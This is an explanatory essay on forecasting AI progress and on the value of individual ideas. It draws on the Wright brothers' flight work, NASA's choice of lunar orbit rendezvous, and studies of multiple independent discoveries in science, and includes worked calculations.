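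AI beat forecasts even sooner on FrontierMath, the set of research-level problems on which Astra later did so well. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* finds that by the end of 2024 an OpenAI model had already passed the median forecast for the end of 2025. In spring 2026 the institute's experts predicted that the longest software tasks AI could do with 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed.

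Other forecasts were far too optimistic. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them in five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still train them.

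Researchers as a group have also expected progress too soon. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers again about 18 tasks from their 2016 survey, and the expected date had moved later for 15 of them. The expected dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants had also moved later.

*AI 2027* is a useful recent test of forecasting because it contained many specific numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%. At 65%, a year of progress in the scenario takes about eighteen months. The scenario was too fast, but it was a good deal closer to reality than many people assumed when they dismissed it as fiction.

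The group's dates have since changed a lot. In December 2025 its model put automated coding in 2031. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By November the authors all expected automated AI researchers in 2027. Forecasters ought to change their minds when the evidence changes, but a forecast that has moved by years several times within twelve months will probably move again.

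The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts have mostly moved their forecasts earlier. Their date for even odds on all tasks was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Forecasters who weigh evidence well can't predict the direction of their next revision, so a run of revisions towards earlier dates suggests that these researchers have been reacting too slowly. However, experts surveyed by Müller and Bostrom in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* had already given even odds by 2040–2050, although for an easier target. The 2024 date falls in the same decade, despite the progress since then.

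Forecasters have recently tended to predict AI's success too late on exams and contests, which have clear right answers, and too early in whole occupations, where much of the work is hard to specify or check. If that continues, AI will keep doing better on benchmarks than forecasters expect, but will take longer than its builders expect to replace workers such as radiologists.

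## Did powered flight and the Moon landing come from individual ideas?

The Wright brothers' aeroplane is a fairly good example of a goal that looked impossible until somebody had the right idea. People who argue for the importance of individual ideas also cite the Apollo Moon landing, which doesn't fit that description, although one engineer's persistence probably made it happen sooner.

### Predictions about flight

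In October 1903 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, tried to launch a piloted, full-sized aeroplane, and it fell into the Potomac river. Two days later an editorial in the New York Times compared inventors with evolution. The writer assumed that a bird with rudimentary wings would need a thousand years to become fit for easy flight, and a wingless one ten thousand. From this he estimated that mathematicians and mechanics together might produce a real flying machine in one million to ten million years. The Wrights flew 69 days after the editorial, according to EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* (2019), a column from an American association of aviation enthusiasts. Evolution was a bad guide to the pace of invention because an inventor whose wing fails can find out why and build another.

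Wilbur Wright had been pessimistic too. In a November 1908 speech in Paris, reproduced by Great Aviation Quotes, he admitted telling his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The biographer Fred Kelly, quoted by O'Malley in *It was encouraging to learn that the work of predecessors could not*, gives the figure as a thousand years. Both versions are recollections of a remark made after a disappointing season, so they are better evidence of Wilbur's mood than of his considered forecast. He was working on wings again within months. Kelly adds that Orville later found it encouraging to learn that earlier experimenters' figures were unreliable, because it meant that flight needed more knowledge rather than that it was impossible.

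Simon Newcomb's denial concerned long-distance flight, so a flight of 59 seconds did not refute it, and it stood slightly longer than people usually suppose. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* recalled his words when the American pilot Harry Atwood flew between the two cities, in stages, in 1911.

### What the Wrights added

An aeroplane can rotate in three ways: pitch (nose up or down), yaw (nose left or right) and roll (one wing drops while the other rises). Most European designers hoped for a machine so stable that it would right itself. American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe To Fly* compares their idea of an aeroplane to a winged motorcar with a chauffeur, and the Wrights' idea to a horse that the rider constantly manages. The Wrights made bicycles, which are usable even though they fall over without a rider.

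The Wright brothers gave the pilot control of pitch, roll and yaw. An elevator in front of the wings raised or lowered the nose. To roll, the pilot pulled wires that twisted the wings, so that one side met the air at a steeper angle and lifted more. But the side with more lift also has more drag, which pulls the nose the wrong way in a turn, so the Wrights added a movable rudder to counteract it. Their third glider, in 1902, had all three controls. A timeline in *The Wilbur and Orville Wright Papers* records 700 to 1,000 glides that autumn, the longest 622½ feet. American Heritage describes control as the decisive element in their success, ahead of their engine and propellers.

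They also found out why their earlier gliders had flown so badly. U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Wright Story* gives the formula they had used:

L = C_L × k × S × V²

Here L is the lift in pounds, S is the wing's area in square feet, and V is the speed of the air in miles per hour. C_L is a lift coefficient that depends on the wing's shape and angle, and the Wrights took it from tables by Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pioneer. Smeaton's coefficient, k, converts the speed of moving air into pressure, and its usual value was 0.005. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission traces this value to a paper on windmills and watermills that the English engineer John Smeaton published in 1759, though others derived the number from his data.

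According to NASA, the Wrights designed their 1901 glider, which weighed 100 pounds, to lift itself and a 150-pound pilot in a wind of 15 miles per hour. The formula therefore predicted 250 pounds of lift. In the air, the glider could barely lift itself. The brothers concluded from their flight measurements that k was closer to 0.0033, and the modern value is 0.00326. Since lift is proportional to k, the prediction should have been:

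250 × (0.0033 ÷ 0.005) = 165 pounds

That is enough to lift the glider and 65 pounds of the pilot's weight. To lift all 250 pounds, the same wing would need a wind of about 18.5 miles per hour, because V has to increase by a factor of the square root of 0.005 ÷ 0.0033. Without a stronger wind, the wing would need about 50 percent more area.

The wrong coefficient explains only part of the failure. NASA puts the glider's real lift at about 83 pounds, a third of the prediction and only half of what the corrected formula gives. The brothers suspected Lilienthal's tables, so in the autumn of 1901 they built a wind tunnel from an old grinder and scraps of wood, with balances made of hacksaw blades and wire. They found the tables largely correct, as *Kitty Hawk in a Box* recounts, but Lilienthal had measured a wing of a different shape from theirs. Their tests showed that long, narrow wings lift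 better than short, broad ones, and they built the 1902 glider accordingly.

The Wright brothers already doubted Smeaton's number because of their glider flights, though popular accounts tend to credit their wind tunnel with correcting it. Langley had also published a lower value in 1891. Almost anyone who measured carefully would have found the mistake, so the correction is a weak example of unique insight. The Wrights' advantage was that they kept measuring until they could design a wing from their own figures.

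Their propeller was more original. Designers of ships' propellers worked largely by trial and error, and nobody had a usable theory for propellers in air. The Wrights treated each blade as a wing moving in a circle, with its lift pointing forwards as thrust, so they could calculate the thrust from their wind-tunnel data. Tests of modern replicas suggest that these propellers turned about three-quarters of the engine's power into thrust, or about 9 of its 12 horsepower. A propeller that converted only half would have delivered 6, and the Wrights' first powered machine, the Flyer, had little power to spare.

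### What they inherited

Around 1800 George Cayley, an English baronet, had designed aircraft in which a fixed wing provided the lift and a separate mechanism provided the thrust, two jobs that flapping wings combine. Lilienthal made about two thousand glides and published his data, and his death in a crash in 1896 turned Wilbur's attention to flight. Octave Chanute, a Chicago engineer, collected and shared experimenters' results, and the Wrights took the basic structure of their wings from the trussed biplane glider he built in 1896.

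The brothers also worked when petrol engines had become light enough for powered flight. In his introduction to Wilbur's 1901 lecture, published as *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Chanute reported engines that weighed 12½ to 15 pounds per horsepower. At that rate, a 12-horsepower engine would weigh 150 to 180 pounds, about as much as a second person. A generation earlier, someone with the same ideas about control could have built an excellent glider but would have had no suitable engine for it. In the same introduction, Chanute named safety and stability as the problem to solve before anyone fitted a motor, so the Wrights' achievement was to solve a problem that was already publicly known.

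Meyer argues in *The Airplane as an Open-Source Invention* that the whole field worked this way. Experimenters in many countries shared their results in publications, clubs and letters, and treated the hundreds of aeronautical patents before 1900 more as sources of information than as property. Wilbur seems to have agreed at first. He described the problem as "too great for one man alone and unaided to solve in secret" in a May 1900 letter to Chanute, in *afflicted with the Belief*. According to WIPO's *The role of patents in the history of aviation*, the brothers withdrew from the exchange once they saw commercial potential in their machine, and Chanute criticised them for it.

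*Open Source Philosophy and the Dawn of Aviation* (2012) reports that Langley received $50,000 from the War Department and $20,000 from the Smithsonian, while the Wrights spent roughly $1,000 of their own. Langley's engine produced 50 horsepower to their 12. But his machine relied on upward-angled wings to level itself and had no active control over roll. It crashed at launch in both attempts in 1903, probably because the structure was too weak, so nobody found out whether a pilot could have controlled it. Still, a team with seventy times the money and four times the power lost to two people with better ideas about what to work on, which supports the argument from individual ideas.

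### How long would the aeroplane have taken without them?

The best evidence comes from France, but French experimenters knew a good deal about the Wrights. Chanute wrote from Paris in 1903 that the brothers' experiments were attracting much attention there (*Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*). Ferdinand Ferber, an army captain who built gliders, urged the French not to let Americans perfect the aeroplane first. In August 1903 the magazine L'Aérophile printed plans of the Wrights' 1902 glider. By the end of January 1904, French builders were building six gliders of that type, according to Dayton History Books.

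The French copies of the Wrights' glider did not fly well. In April 1904, Chanute told Wilbur that Ferber had managed only 9 metres and that his pupil Gabriel Voisin had once hovered for 5¼ seconds. The Wrights' longest glide two years earlier had covered about 190 metres. Ernest Archdeacon, a wealthy lawyer who sponsored French aviation, had his copy modified "to suit French ideas", according to an editor's note to Chanute's letters. *The French Connection* finds that the French experimenters copied the design without studying the reasons for it, and missed the importance of control. When their versions failed, they concluded that the Wrights had achieved little. Archdeacon wrote to the brothers in 1905 that he frankly did not believe them.

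Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian living in Paris, made the first powered flights in Europe in the autumn of 1906. It is hard to tell how much he owed to the Wrights. His machine had its steering surface in front, as theirs did, but its wings were box kites, which the Australian Lawrence Hargrave had invented. The Voisin brothers then built an aeroplane for Henri Farman, an Englishman living in France, who flew a circular kilometre on 13 January 1908, the date given in Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*. The Voisins at least claimed to know the Wrights' work very well. Wright (1908) complained in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* that in 1907 they had offered to supply a complete scale drawing of the Wrights' machine.

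| Achievement | Wrights | Rivals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A powered take-off and flight with a pilot | December 1903 | Santos-Dumont, October 1906 | 2 years 10 months |
| A full circle | September 1904 | Farman, January 1908 | 3 years 4 months |
| A practical aeroplane that banks, turns and stays up for half an hour | October 1905 | 1909, in American Heritage's judgement | More than 3 years |

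These gaps probably understate how much the Wrights sped up powered flight, because their rivals had help from them. American Heritage describes French aviation as inert until news of the 1902 glider arrived. It also attributes the progress of 1909 to Wilbur, who first flew in public near Le Mans in August 1908 and then made more than a hundred flights in France. Before then, the brothers had not flown for almost three years, while they looked for buyers and kept their machine out of sight. As a result, the world benefited much less from their lead than it could have.

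But other people were not fifty years behind the Wrights. Engines kept improving, and power can make up for a mediocre wing or propeller. Santos-Dumont's machine was much less efficient than the Flyer, but it had a 50-horsepower engine. In that sense, the Wrights' aerodynamic data and propeller theory were efficiency gains. Their method of control was closer to an enabling idea. Farman flew his circle by making a wide, flat turn with the rudder, but a pilot who cannot correct a roll is in trouble as soon as the wind gusts. However, in 1868 the English inventor Matthew Boulton had already patented ailerons, the hinged flaps that control roll on modern aeroplanes. The French experimenter Robert Esnault-Pelterie tried similar flaps on a glider in 1904, though he was working from the Wrights' example.

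A delay of five to ten years for a practical aeroplane seems more plausible than one of three, but this is a guess, because nobody can rerun history without the 1903 lecture in Paris. The case does show that two people with the right approach can bring an invention forward by several years if others have already supplied most of what they need.

### Three ways to land on the Moon

President Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing on 25 May 1961, three weeks after the first American had gone into space for fifteen minutes. Robert Gilruth, who led the group in charge of NASA's crewed flights, was aghast. Hansen (1995), in *Enchanted Rendezvous*, a history published by NASA, makes clear that the timetable was what shocked him. A lunar landing was already NASA's long-term goal, and its engineers were arguing about how to do it. They had three main options:

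- **Direct ascent:** one enormous rocket sends a ship to the Moon, where the whole ship lands and then takes off for home.
- **Earth orbit rendezvous:** smaller rockets launch the ship in pieces, which meet in orbit around the Earth. The assembled ship then lands on the Moon as in direct ascent.
- **Lunar orbit rendezvous:** the main ship stays in orbit around the Moon while a small lander takes two astronauts down. Its upper half brings them back to the ship, and they discard it before going home.

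Direct ascent needed a rocket called Nova, with twelve million pounds of thrust, which existed only on paper. Lunar orbit rendezvous needed only one rocket the size of the Saturn V, which NASA eventually built. The sizes differed because anything a ship carries down to the Moon and back up needs fuel for both trips.

The rocket equation gives the amount:

m₀ ÷ m₁ = e^(Δv ÷ vₑ)

Here m₀ is the mass before the engine fires and m₁ the mass afterwards, so the difference is the propellant used. Δv is the required change of speed, and vₑ is the speed of the exhaust. Getting down from low lunar orbit takes about 2.1 km/s and getting back takes about 1.9 km/s, which makes 4.0 km/s in all. Orbital speed is only about 1.6 km/s, but a lander also has to hold itself up against gravity while it brakes, hovers and climbs. The exhaust of the Apollo lander's engines left at about 3.05 km/s. So:

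e^(4.0 ÷ 3.05) ≈ 3.7

To land one tonne on the Moon and return it to orbit, a ship has to start with 3.7 tonnes, of which 2.7 are propellant. Leaving that tonne in orbit saves all 2.7 tonnes of propellant. The heat shield, for example, can stay in orbit because the astronauts need it to re-enter the Earth's atmosphere but not on the Moon. For equipment that would otherwise be left on the surface, the saving would be only about one tonne of propellant per tonne of equipment, since it doesn't have to come back up.

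Apollo 11's actual weights show what this meant for the whole mission. In lunar orbit, the main ship weighed about 17 tonnes and the lander about 15, making 32 in total. If the main ship had landed instead, it would have needed to start from orbit at:

17 × 3.7 ≈ 63 tonnes

That is about twice as much, even without counting landing legs or bigger tanks. A Saturn V weighed about 65 tonnes at launch for every tonne it sent towards the Moon, so a spacecraft twice as heavy would have required either two Saturn Vs, roughly what Earth orbit rendezvous called for, or a rocket twice the size, roughly what direct ascent called for.

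### Who thought of it?

Houbolt, who worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, usually gets the credit for lunar orbit rendezvous. According to Hansen's history, several people had the idea before Houbolt took it up. Yuri Kondratyuk, a self-taught rocket theorist in the Russian Empire, described its essentials in 1916. In 1948 H.E. Ross told the British Interplanetary Society that it would reduce the launch weight by a factor of 2.6. Nobody at Langley seems to have known of either man's work.

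William Michael, another Langley engineer, used a simple calculation in early 1960 to show that leaving the fuel and equipment for the journey home in a "parking orbit" would save at least half the mission's weight. On the morning he presented it to his boss, a visiting team from the aircraft company Chance-Vought, led by Thomas Dolan, presented the same basic idea with a detachable landing craft. Some at Langley suspected that Dolan had picked up the idea there on an earlier visit, and Hansen thinks the truth will never be known.

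Michael never published his two-page paper, which had confusing charts and did not mention a separate lander. Houbolt, who had been studying how spacecraft could meet in orbit, did his own rough calculations around the same time and became convinced that the method would simplify everything, from development to the countdown. He vowed to dedicate himself to it.

At least four people had described the method or an important part of it before anyone at NASA headquarters took it seriously, two of them before NASA existed. The idea follows from an equation that every rocket engineer knows, so it was not scarce, but NASA lacked a reason to listen to the people who had it.

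### Houbolt's campaign

The strongest objection was the fear that a failed rendezvous in orbit around the Moon would leave the crew to die there, whereas they could come home if one failed in Earth orbit. In 1961, nobody had ever brought two spacecraft together. Houbolt replied that the alternatives were more dangerous because they meant backing a huge ship down onto unknown ground.

Engineers also had a reasonable objection to Houbolt's method, since a separate lander needs its own pressurised cabin, guidance and electricity, which all add weight. When Houbolt told NASA's leaders in December 1960 that his method would cut the weight by a factor of 2 to 2.5, Max Faget, one of the agency's best spacecraft designers, jumped up and said, "His figures lie." Faget was partly right. Houbolt spoke of bringing down 7,000 pounds rather than 150,000, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of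 the lunar spacecraft, but the lander that flew weighed more than 33,000 pounds. The method still halved the weight, as the calculation above shows. Houbolt had also predicted that a ship for direct ascent would get heavier during development.

In June 1961 a NASA committee ranked the ways of using rendezvous to reach the Moon. None of its six voting members put Houbolt's method, lunar orbit rendezvous, first. It finished only slightly ahead of a plan to land fuel and parts on the Moon without a crew and have the astronauts assemble their return ship there, which one member ranked first. The chairman of the next committee refused to discuss lunar orbit rendezvous because it was outside their instructions, and told Houbolt to write his own report if he felt so strongly. In July, colleagues praised a conference talk Houbolt had rehearsed but advised him to cut the part about lunar orbit rendezvous.

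Houbolt got a proper hearing in August, when a committee on large rockets asked Langley to study the method alongside the others. He and his colleagues produced two volumes. He was still angry about the earlier committee, so on 15 November he bypassed his superiors and wrote a nine-page letter to Robert Seamans, NASA's second-in-command. "Do we want to go to the moon or not?" he asked. In *Do we want to get to the Moon or not?*, Alessi considers the letter one of the most important and professionally risky documents in NASA's history.

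Seamans passed it on, and a new official, Joseph Shea, went to Langley in January 1962 to look into it. Gilruth's engineers told him they were coming round to the idea. Wernher von Braun, who ran the centre that built the rockets, surprised his staff by endorsing it on 7 June, even though Earth orbit rendezvous would have given them more rockets to build. NASA announced the decision on 11 July, though Kennedy's science adviser still opposed it.

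### How much difference did Houbolt make?

Gilruth said NASA would have chosen the method without Houbolt's "somewhat frantic efforts". But Seamans remembered only disdain for the method in Gilruth's group during 1961. George Low, a senior official who had once accepted a subordinate's advice against the method, credited the letter with bringing it back into consideration. Isadore Garrick, Houbolt's division chief, was practically certain that NASA would have taken several more years to adopt the method without him. Garrick liked Houbolt, though he had also watched the campaign closely. Gilruth had a stake in who got the credit too, since Houbolt's version made his group look slow.

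Faget's recollections support Gilruth's case. By early 1962 his team was trying to design a big ship that could land on the Moon, but could not find a way to let the astronauts see the ground. They considered a porch on the outside, which the crew would have to throw away before take-off, and a glass bubble like a helicopter's. Every option had serious flaws, and lunar orbit rendezvous was "the only sensible alternative". The team would have faced this problem without Houbolt, and Dolan's company and several people at Langley could have suggested the solution, though perhaps not as loudly.

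He may therefore have saved NASA a year or two. That mattered a great deal for meeting Kennedy's deadline, because Apollo 11 landed with only five months of the decade left, but it made very little difference to whether people could reach the Moon.

Hansen goes further and suggests that without lunar orbit rendezvous, perhaps nobody would have landed on the Moon even by 1995. Low thought that Apollo would probably have failed with any other method. They may be right about the other methods, but it doesn't follow that Houbolt was indispensable. He was indispensable only if, without him, NASA would have struggled with a failing plan for years and never reconsidered lunar orbit rendezvous, which was already in its files.

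The idea also needed an enormous organisation to carry it out. Popular Science's *Remembering John Houbolt, NASA’s Voice in the Wilderness* mentions hundreds of thousands of people. The usual estimate is about 400,000 at the peak, most working for contractors. NASA told Congress in 1973 that Apollo had cost $25.4 billion, more than $250 billion at 2020 prices. The Soviet Union also planned to land using lunar orbit rendezvous, but its giant rocket, the N1, failed in all four test launches, and no cosmonaut ever used the method.

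If one person's decision made the Moon landing possible in the 1960s, it was more likely Kennedy's than Houbolt's. Hansen says Kennedy was the one who needed convincing, until the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit in April 1961 and the invasion of Cuba failed a few days later. Richard Woolley had doubted that anyone would ever pay for space travel, and he was wrong because of events like these, which no engineer controlled.

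### Why success stories cannot settle the matter

Even if the Moon landing did depend on a single idea, the way the examples were chosen would still be a problem. Business Jet Traveler's list of bad predictions includes the New York Times editorial, Wilbur's fifty-year estimate and a flat denial attributed to the physicist Lord Kelvin. Such a list includes only predictions that turned out to be wrong.

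Stories of projects that succeeded after experts dismissed them as impossible don't show how often such projects succeed. Five successes could come from 10 dismissed projects, a 50% success rate, or from 1,000, a 0.5% success rate. Someone who collects only the successes would have the same five stories in either case, and would have to count the failures to tell the difference.

Other ambitious aerospace projects of the period failed. From 1946 the United States spent about $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber, and Kennedy cancelled the project two months before his Moon speech. In August 1969, just after Apollo 11 returned, von Braun proposed landing people on Mars in 1982. He had the same agency and record of success as in 1961, and far more experience, but he lacked the money. No known law of physics rules out either project, whereas perpetual motion, which inventors pursued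 for centuries with equal confidence, is impossible however much anyone spends.

A fair count of successes and failures would be more useful than a list of successes, but human-level machine intelligence might still be an unusual case. People had specific reasons to expect that powered flight and a Moon landing would succeed. Birds flew, gliders carried people, and Chanute could name the remaining problem in 1901. Houbolt could estimate with a rough calculation how much weight his method would save, and Apollo's actual weights later supported his estimate. In arguments about AI, the brain serves as evidence that the goal is possible, as birds did for flight. But there is no agreed list of what is missing, and nobody has a formula for how much a new idea would contribute.

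## How soon would someone else have had the same idea?

The Wrights' closest rivals were about three years behind them, and several people had thought of NASA's way of landing on the Moon before Houbolt took it up. But these are only two famous cases, so they may not be typical. The usual value of one researcher's idea depends on how often someone else would have had the same idea, and how long that person would have taken. Scholars have been counting cases where more than one person had the same idea for a century. The length of the delay is much harder to measure, because most people stop looking for an idea once someone else has published it.

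### Lists of repeated discoveries

An independent discovery, or multiple, happens when two or more people make the same discovery without knowing of each other's work. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas of Columbia University published a list of 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had collected more than 260, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025).

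Merton concluded that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). He thought that only discoveries with a single finder needed explaining. Part of his evidence was Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist who left many findings unpublished, which others later rediscovered. Merton also argued that scientists often abandon their work when a rival publishes first, which hides many second discoveries. That is plausible, but it makes his claim very hard to refute, since he could explain any single finder by supposing that the rivals gave up.

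Even if he was right, the second finder might have come much later. The jet engine is a standard example of a multiple discovery, but Frank Whittle applied for his patent in Britain in 1930, about five years before Hans von Ohain developed his design in Germany, and five years is a substantial acceleration.

The lists also cannot show how common multiples are. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy points out that they prove only that several people can have the same idea, because nobody compiled them from a complete record of ideas. Historians study famous discoveries most closely, so those are the ones for which they are most likely to find a second discoverer. The count also depends on how loosely a discovery is described. Two machines may be the same invention if both are described as "the telephone", but different inventions if the description includes how they work. Critics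 attacked the 1922 list for this kind of imprecision, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*.

In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that we usually know which scientists made a discovery but not how many others tried and failed. Without that number, we can't say how many people must work on a problem before a solution becomes likely.

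### Could multiples be chance?

The psychologist Dean Simonton used the lists to test whether luck alone could explain the pattern. Kelly (2010) takes Simonton's work as evidence that inventors are interchangeable, but the mathematics is also consistent with individual inventors mattering more than that.

If many people each have a small chance of finding an idea, the number who succeed follows a Poisson distribution:

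P(k) = μᵏ × e^(−μ) ÷ k!

Here k is the number of finders and μ is the average number of finders per idea. In a list of 579 multiples, Simonton counted 449 with two finders, 104 with three and 18 with four. With μ = 0.8, the formula predicts similar counts of about 435, 116 and 23.

The same formula gives the shares of ideas that the list leaves out. At μ = 0.8, nobody finds 45% of the ideas, one person finds 36%, and two or more people find the remaining 19%. Hundreds of multiples could therefore exist even if nearly half of all ideas went undiscovered in the period, so they don't show that discoveries are inevitable.

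These shares are much less reliable than the fit suggests, because they are extrapolated from a list that contains only multiples. Computer simulations with different assumptions, for example about whether scientists hear of each other's failures, produce the same mix of double, triple and quadruple discoveries but different numbers of ideas that nobody finds.

### Counting across whole fields

A better method is to start with all the work in a field and count the repeats. Clancy collects several such attempts, including a 1966 survey by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, a study of new technical terms by Painter and colleagues, and a study of patent disputes by Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds.

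*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses unusually good data from structural biology. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to upload each structure to a shared database, which keeps it hidden until the paper is published. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had finished the same work without knowing about each other, even if the losing team never published.

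Bikard, who studies innovation at the business school INSEAD, instead searched for pairs of papers that other scientists regularly cite side by side, as they do when they credit two teams with the same discovery.

| Study | What counted as a repeat | Result | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom, 1,947 academics | A rival has already anticipated the respondent's current project | 1.2% of respondents, or perhaps 2.5% over a whole project | Misses rivals the respondent hasn't heard of |
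| Hill and Stein, protein structures, 1999–2017 | Two teams upload near-identical structures before either publishes | 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or 5% | Misses teams that had not finished |
| Painter and colleagues, evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Several papers introduce the same lasting term in one year | 197 of 3,488 terms, or 5.6% | Counts one author's two papers as a repeat |
| Bikard, biomedical papers | Later papers repeatedly cite two papers together | 10,927 pairs among 29.3 million papers | Misses papers with few citations |
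| Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds, US patents, 1998–2014 | The patent office decides which applicant invented first | 1,329 decisions, about 0.02% of patents | Misses inventors who never applied |

The highest rate in the table is more than 200 times the lowest, so the result depends heavily on the method of counting. Still, all the rates are low. Scientists expect far more competition. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists how likely a rival was to beat them between submission and publication, and the average guess was 27%, compared with a true figure of about 3%.

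### A simple model of the wait

Suppose n groups are looking for an idea, and each has a yearly chance r of finding it. Together they find it at a rate of about nr a year, so the expected wait is:

1 ÷ (n × r)

If twenty groups each have a 5% chance per year of having the idea, it will take 1 ÷ (20 × 0.05) = 1 year on average for one of them to have it. With only two such groups, it will take 1 ÷ (2 × 0.05) = 10 years on average.

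In this model, if one of the twenty groups finds the idea, the other nineteen would have needed another 1 ÷ (19 × 0.05) ≈ 1.05 years on average, so the finder brought the idea forward by about a year. In the field with two groups, the other group would have needed another twenty years on average.

Before anyone has succeeded, an extra group is worth less than this, because it probably won't be first. Adding a second group shortens the expected wait by ten years, but adding a twentieth shortens it by only 19 days. This is why individuals are more replaceable in crowded fields. It also supports Merton's warning to research funders that if they cut "wasteful duplication" down to one group per problem, a discovery that seemed inevitable may not happen for a long time.

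Merton thought a scientific genius did the work of many lesser scientists. Such a person speeds up a discovery much more when few others are looking for it. Suppose a genius has a 50% yearly rate of finding an idea, ten times that of an ordinary group. Adding the genius to a field of twenty ordinary groups would shorten the expected wait from twelve months to eight, while adding them to a field of two would shorten it from ten years to about twenty months.

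Clancy uses the measured rates to estimate how long it would take someone else to publish an abandoned idea. If a researcher drops a one-year project and other people have a 2–3% chance of publishing the idea each year, the chance that nobody publishes it within twenty years is 54–67% (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). That would make most researchers surprisingly hard to replace.

For structural biology, though, this is probably too pessimistic. The 3% chance that Hill and Stein measured covers only the time between uploading and publication, usually two to six months. A 3% chance every four months is nearly 9% a year, and the chance that nobody else succeeds in twenty years falls to about 16%. This estimate is still rough, because rivals tend to start when a new technique appears, so the rate is probably different in years without one.

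### Important ideas attract more people

How soon an average paper's findings would be rediscovered is a poor guide to how soon a breakthrough would be. Clancy reports from an earlier draft of Hill and Stein's study that structures with several discoverers received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year, the chance that nobody rediscovers it in twenty years is only 12%.

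Hill and Stein (2025) confirm in *Race to the Bottom* that structures with more obvious promise attract more competition. The difference is modest over most of the range. Structures at the 90th percentile of promise received 30% more uploads than those at the 10th, according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. In the model, 30% more groups would cut a ten-year wait to just under eight. At the extreme, though, the most popular group of proteins received almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group.

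This applies only to ideas whose importance people can see in advance. Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are those that look minor until someone makes them, because few people are looking for them. A researcher who pursues an unfashionable idea that turns out to be important could therefore save much more time than one who is first to reach an idea that many others are pursuing.

### Ideas that waited for decades

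Gregor Mendel, a monk in Brno, published the basic rules of heredity in 1866 after years of crossing pea plants. Few biologists noticed. In the spring of 1900, Hugo de Vries in the Netherlands and Carl Correns in Germany each published similar results and found that Mendel had preceded them. Historians usually add a third rediscoverer, Erich von Tschermak, though they dispute how well he understood the rules and how independently the three worked.

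Mendel was 34 years ahead, but he did not speed up genetics by 34 years, because hardly anybody used his paper. Merton argued that a repeated discovery can be useful because a finding that scientists overlooked is more likely to reach them if somebody makes it again.

The cluster in 1900 also shows a weakness in the model, which assumes a steady chance of discovery. If the chance had been 1 in 34 every year, another rediscovery within a year of the first would have been only about 3% likely. More likely, the chance had risen. By 1900 biologists had watched chromosomes divide, and more of them were experimenting with hybrids.

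The maser, a device that amplifies microwaves and led to the laser, has a similar history. The historian Joan Bromberg noted that its scientific and technical ingredients had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them, as (Roughly) Daily recounts. Yet Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov were developing the same idea in Moscow within a year or two of Townes. So a long wait before someone has an idea doesn't prove that the next person would have taken as long.

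General relativity is harder to judge. Some people claim that without Albert Einstein nobody would have found it until the 1970s. Others reply that the mathematician David Hilbert reached its central equations at almost the same time as Einstein, in November 1915. But Hilbert had heard Einstein lecture on the theory that summer and built on his approach. Hilbert could have taken the last step without Einstein, but that isn't evidence that he would have taken the earlier ones.

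The MIT Press Reader's *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* argues that a discovery seems to have been "in the air" only in hindsight, when people line up the coincidences that led to it. Studying scientists who were cut off from each other is one way to avoid this hindsight. Clancy describes research on the First World War, which delayed journals from enemy countries by more than a year. The two sides' paper titles became less alike each year until the war ended, so the two groups were not simply making the same discoveries in parallel.

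The Cold War separated American and Soviet mathematicians for decades. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had failed for twenty years to solve a problem, and had asked everyone in America he thought might know the answer. After the Cold War ended, he took the problem to a Soviet mathematician and learned that Soviet researchers had already done a lot of work on such problems. This is good evidence that a whole country of able people can miss something for decades, though it doesn't show how often they miss something important.

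### What happens when a scientist is lost

Economists have also studied what happens to a field when a leading scientist dies. In "Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin compared the specialities of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar specialities whose leading scientists lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the area, while outsiders published about 8% more papers on average. The outsiders' papers were unusually likely to be highly cited, and they drew on different earlier work.

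When a star dies, collaborators fare worse than the field as a whole. In a 2010 study of 112 such deaths, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang found that co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% and did not recover. A co-author can lose a source of ideas that nobody else replaces, even if the field does well.

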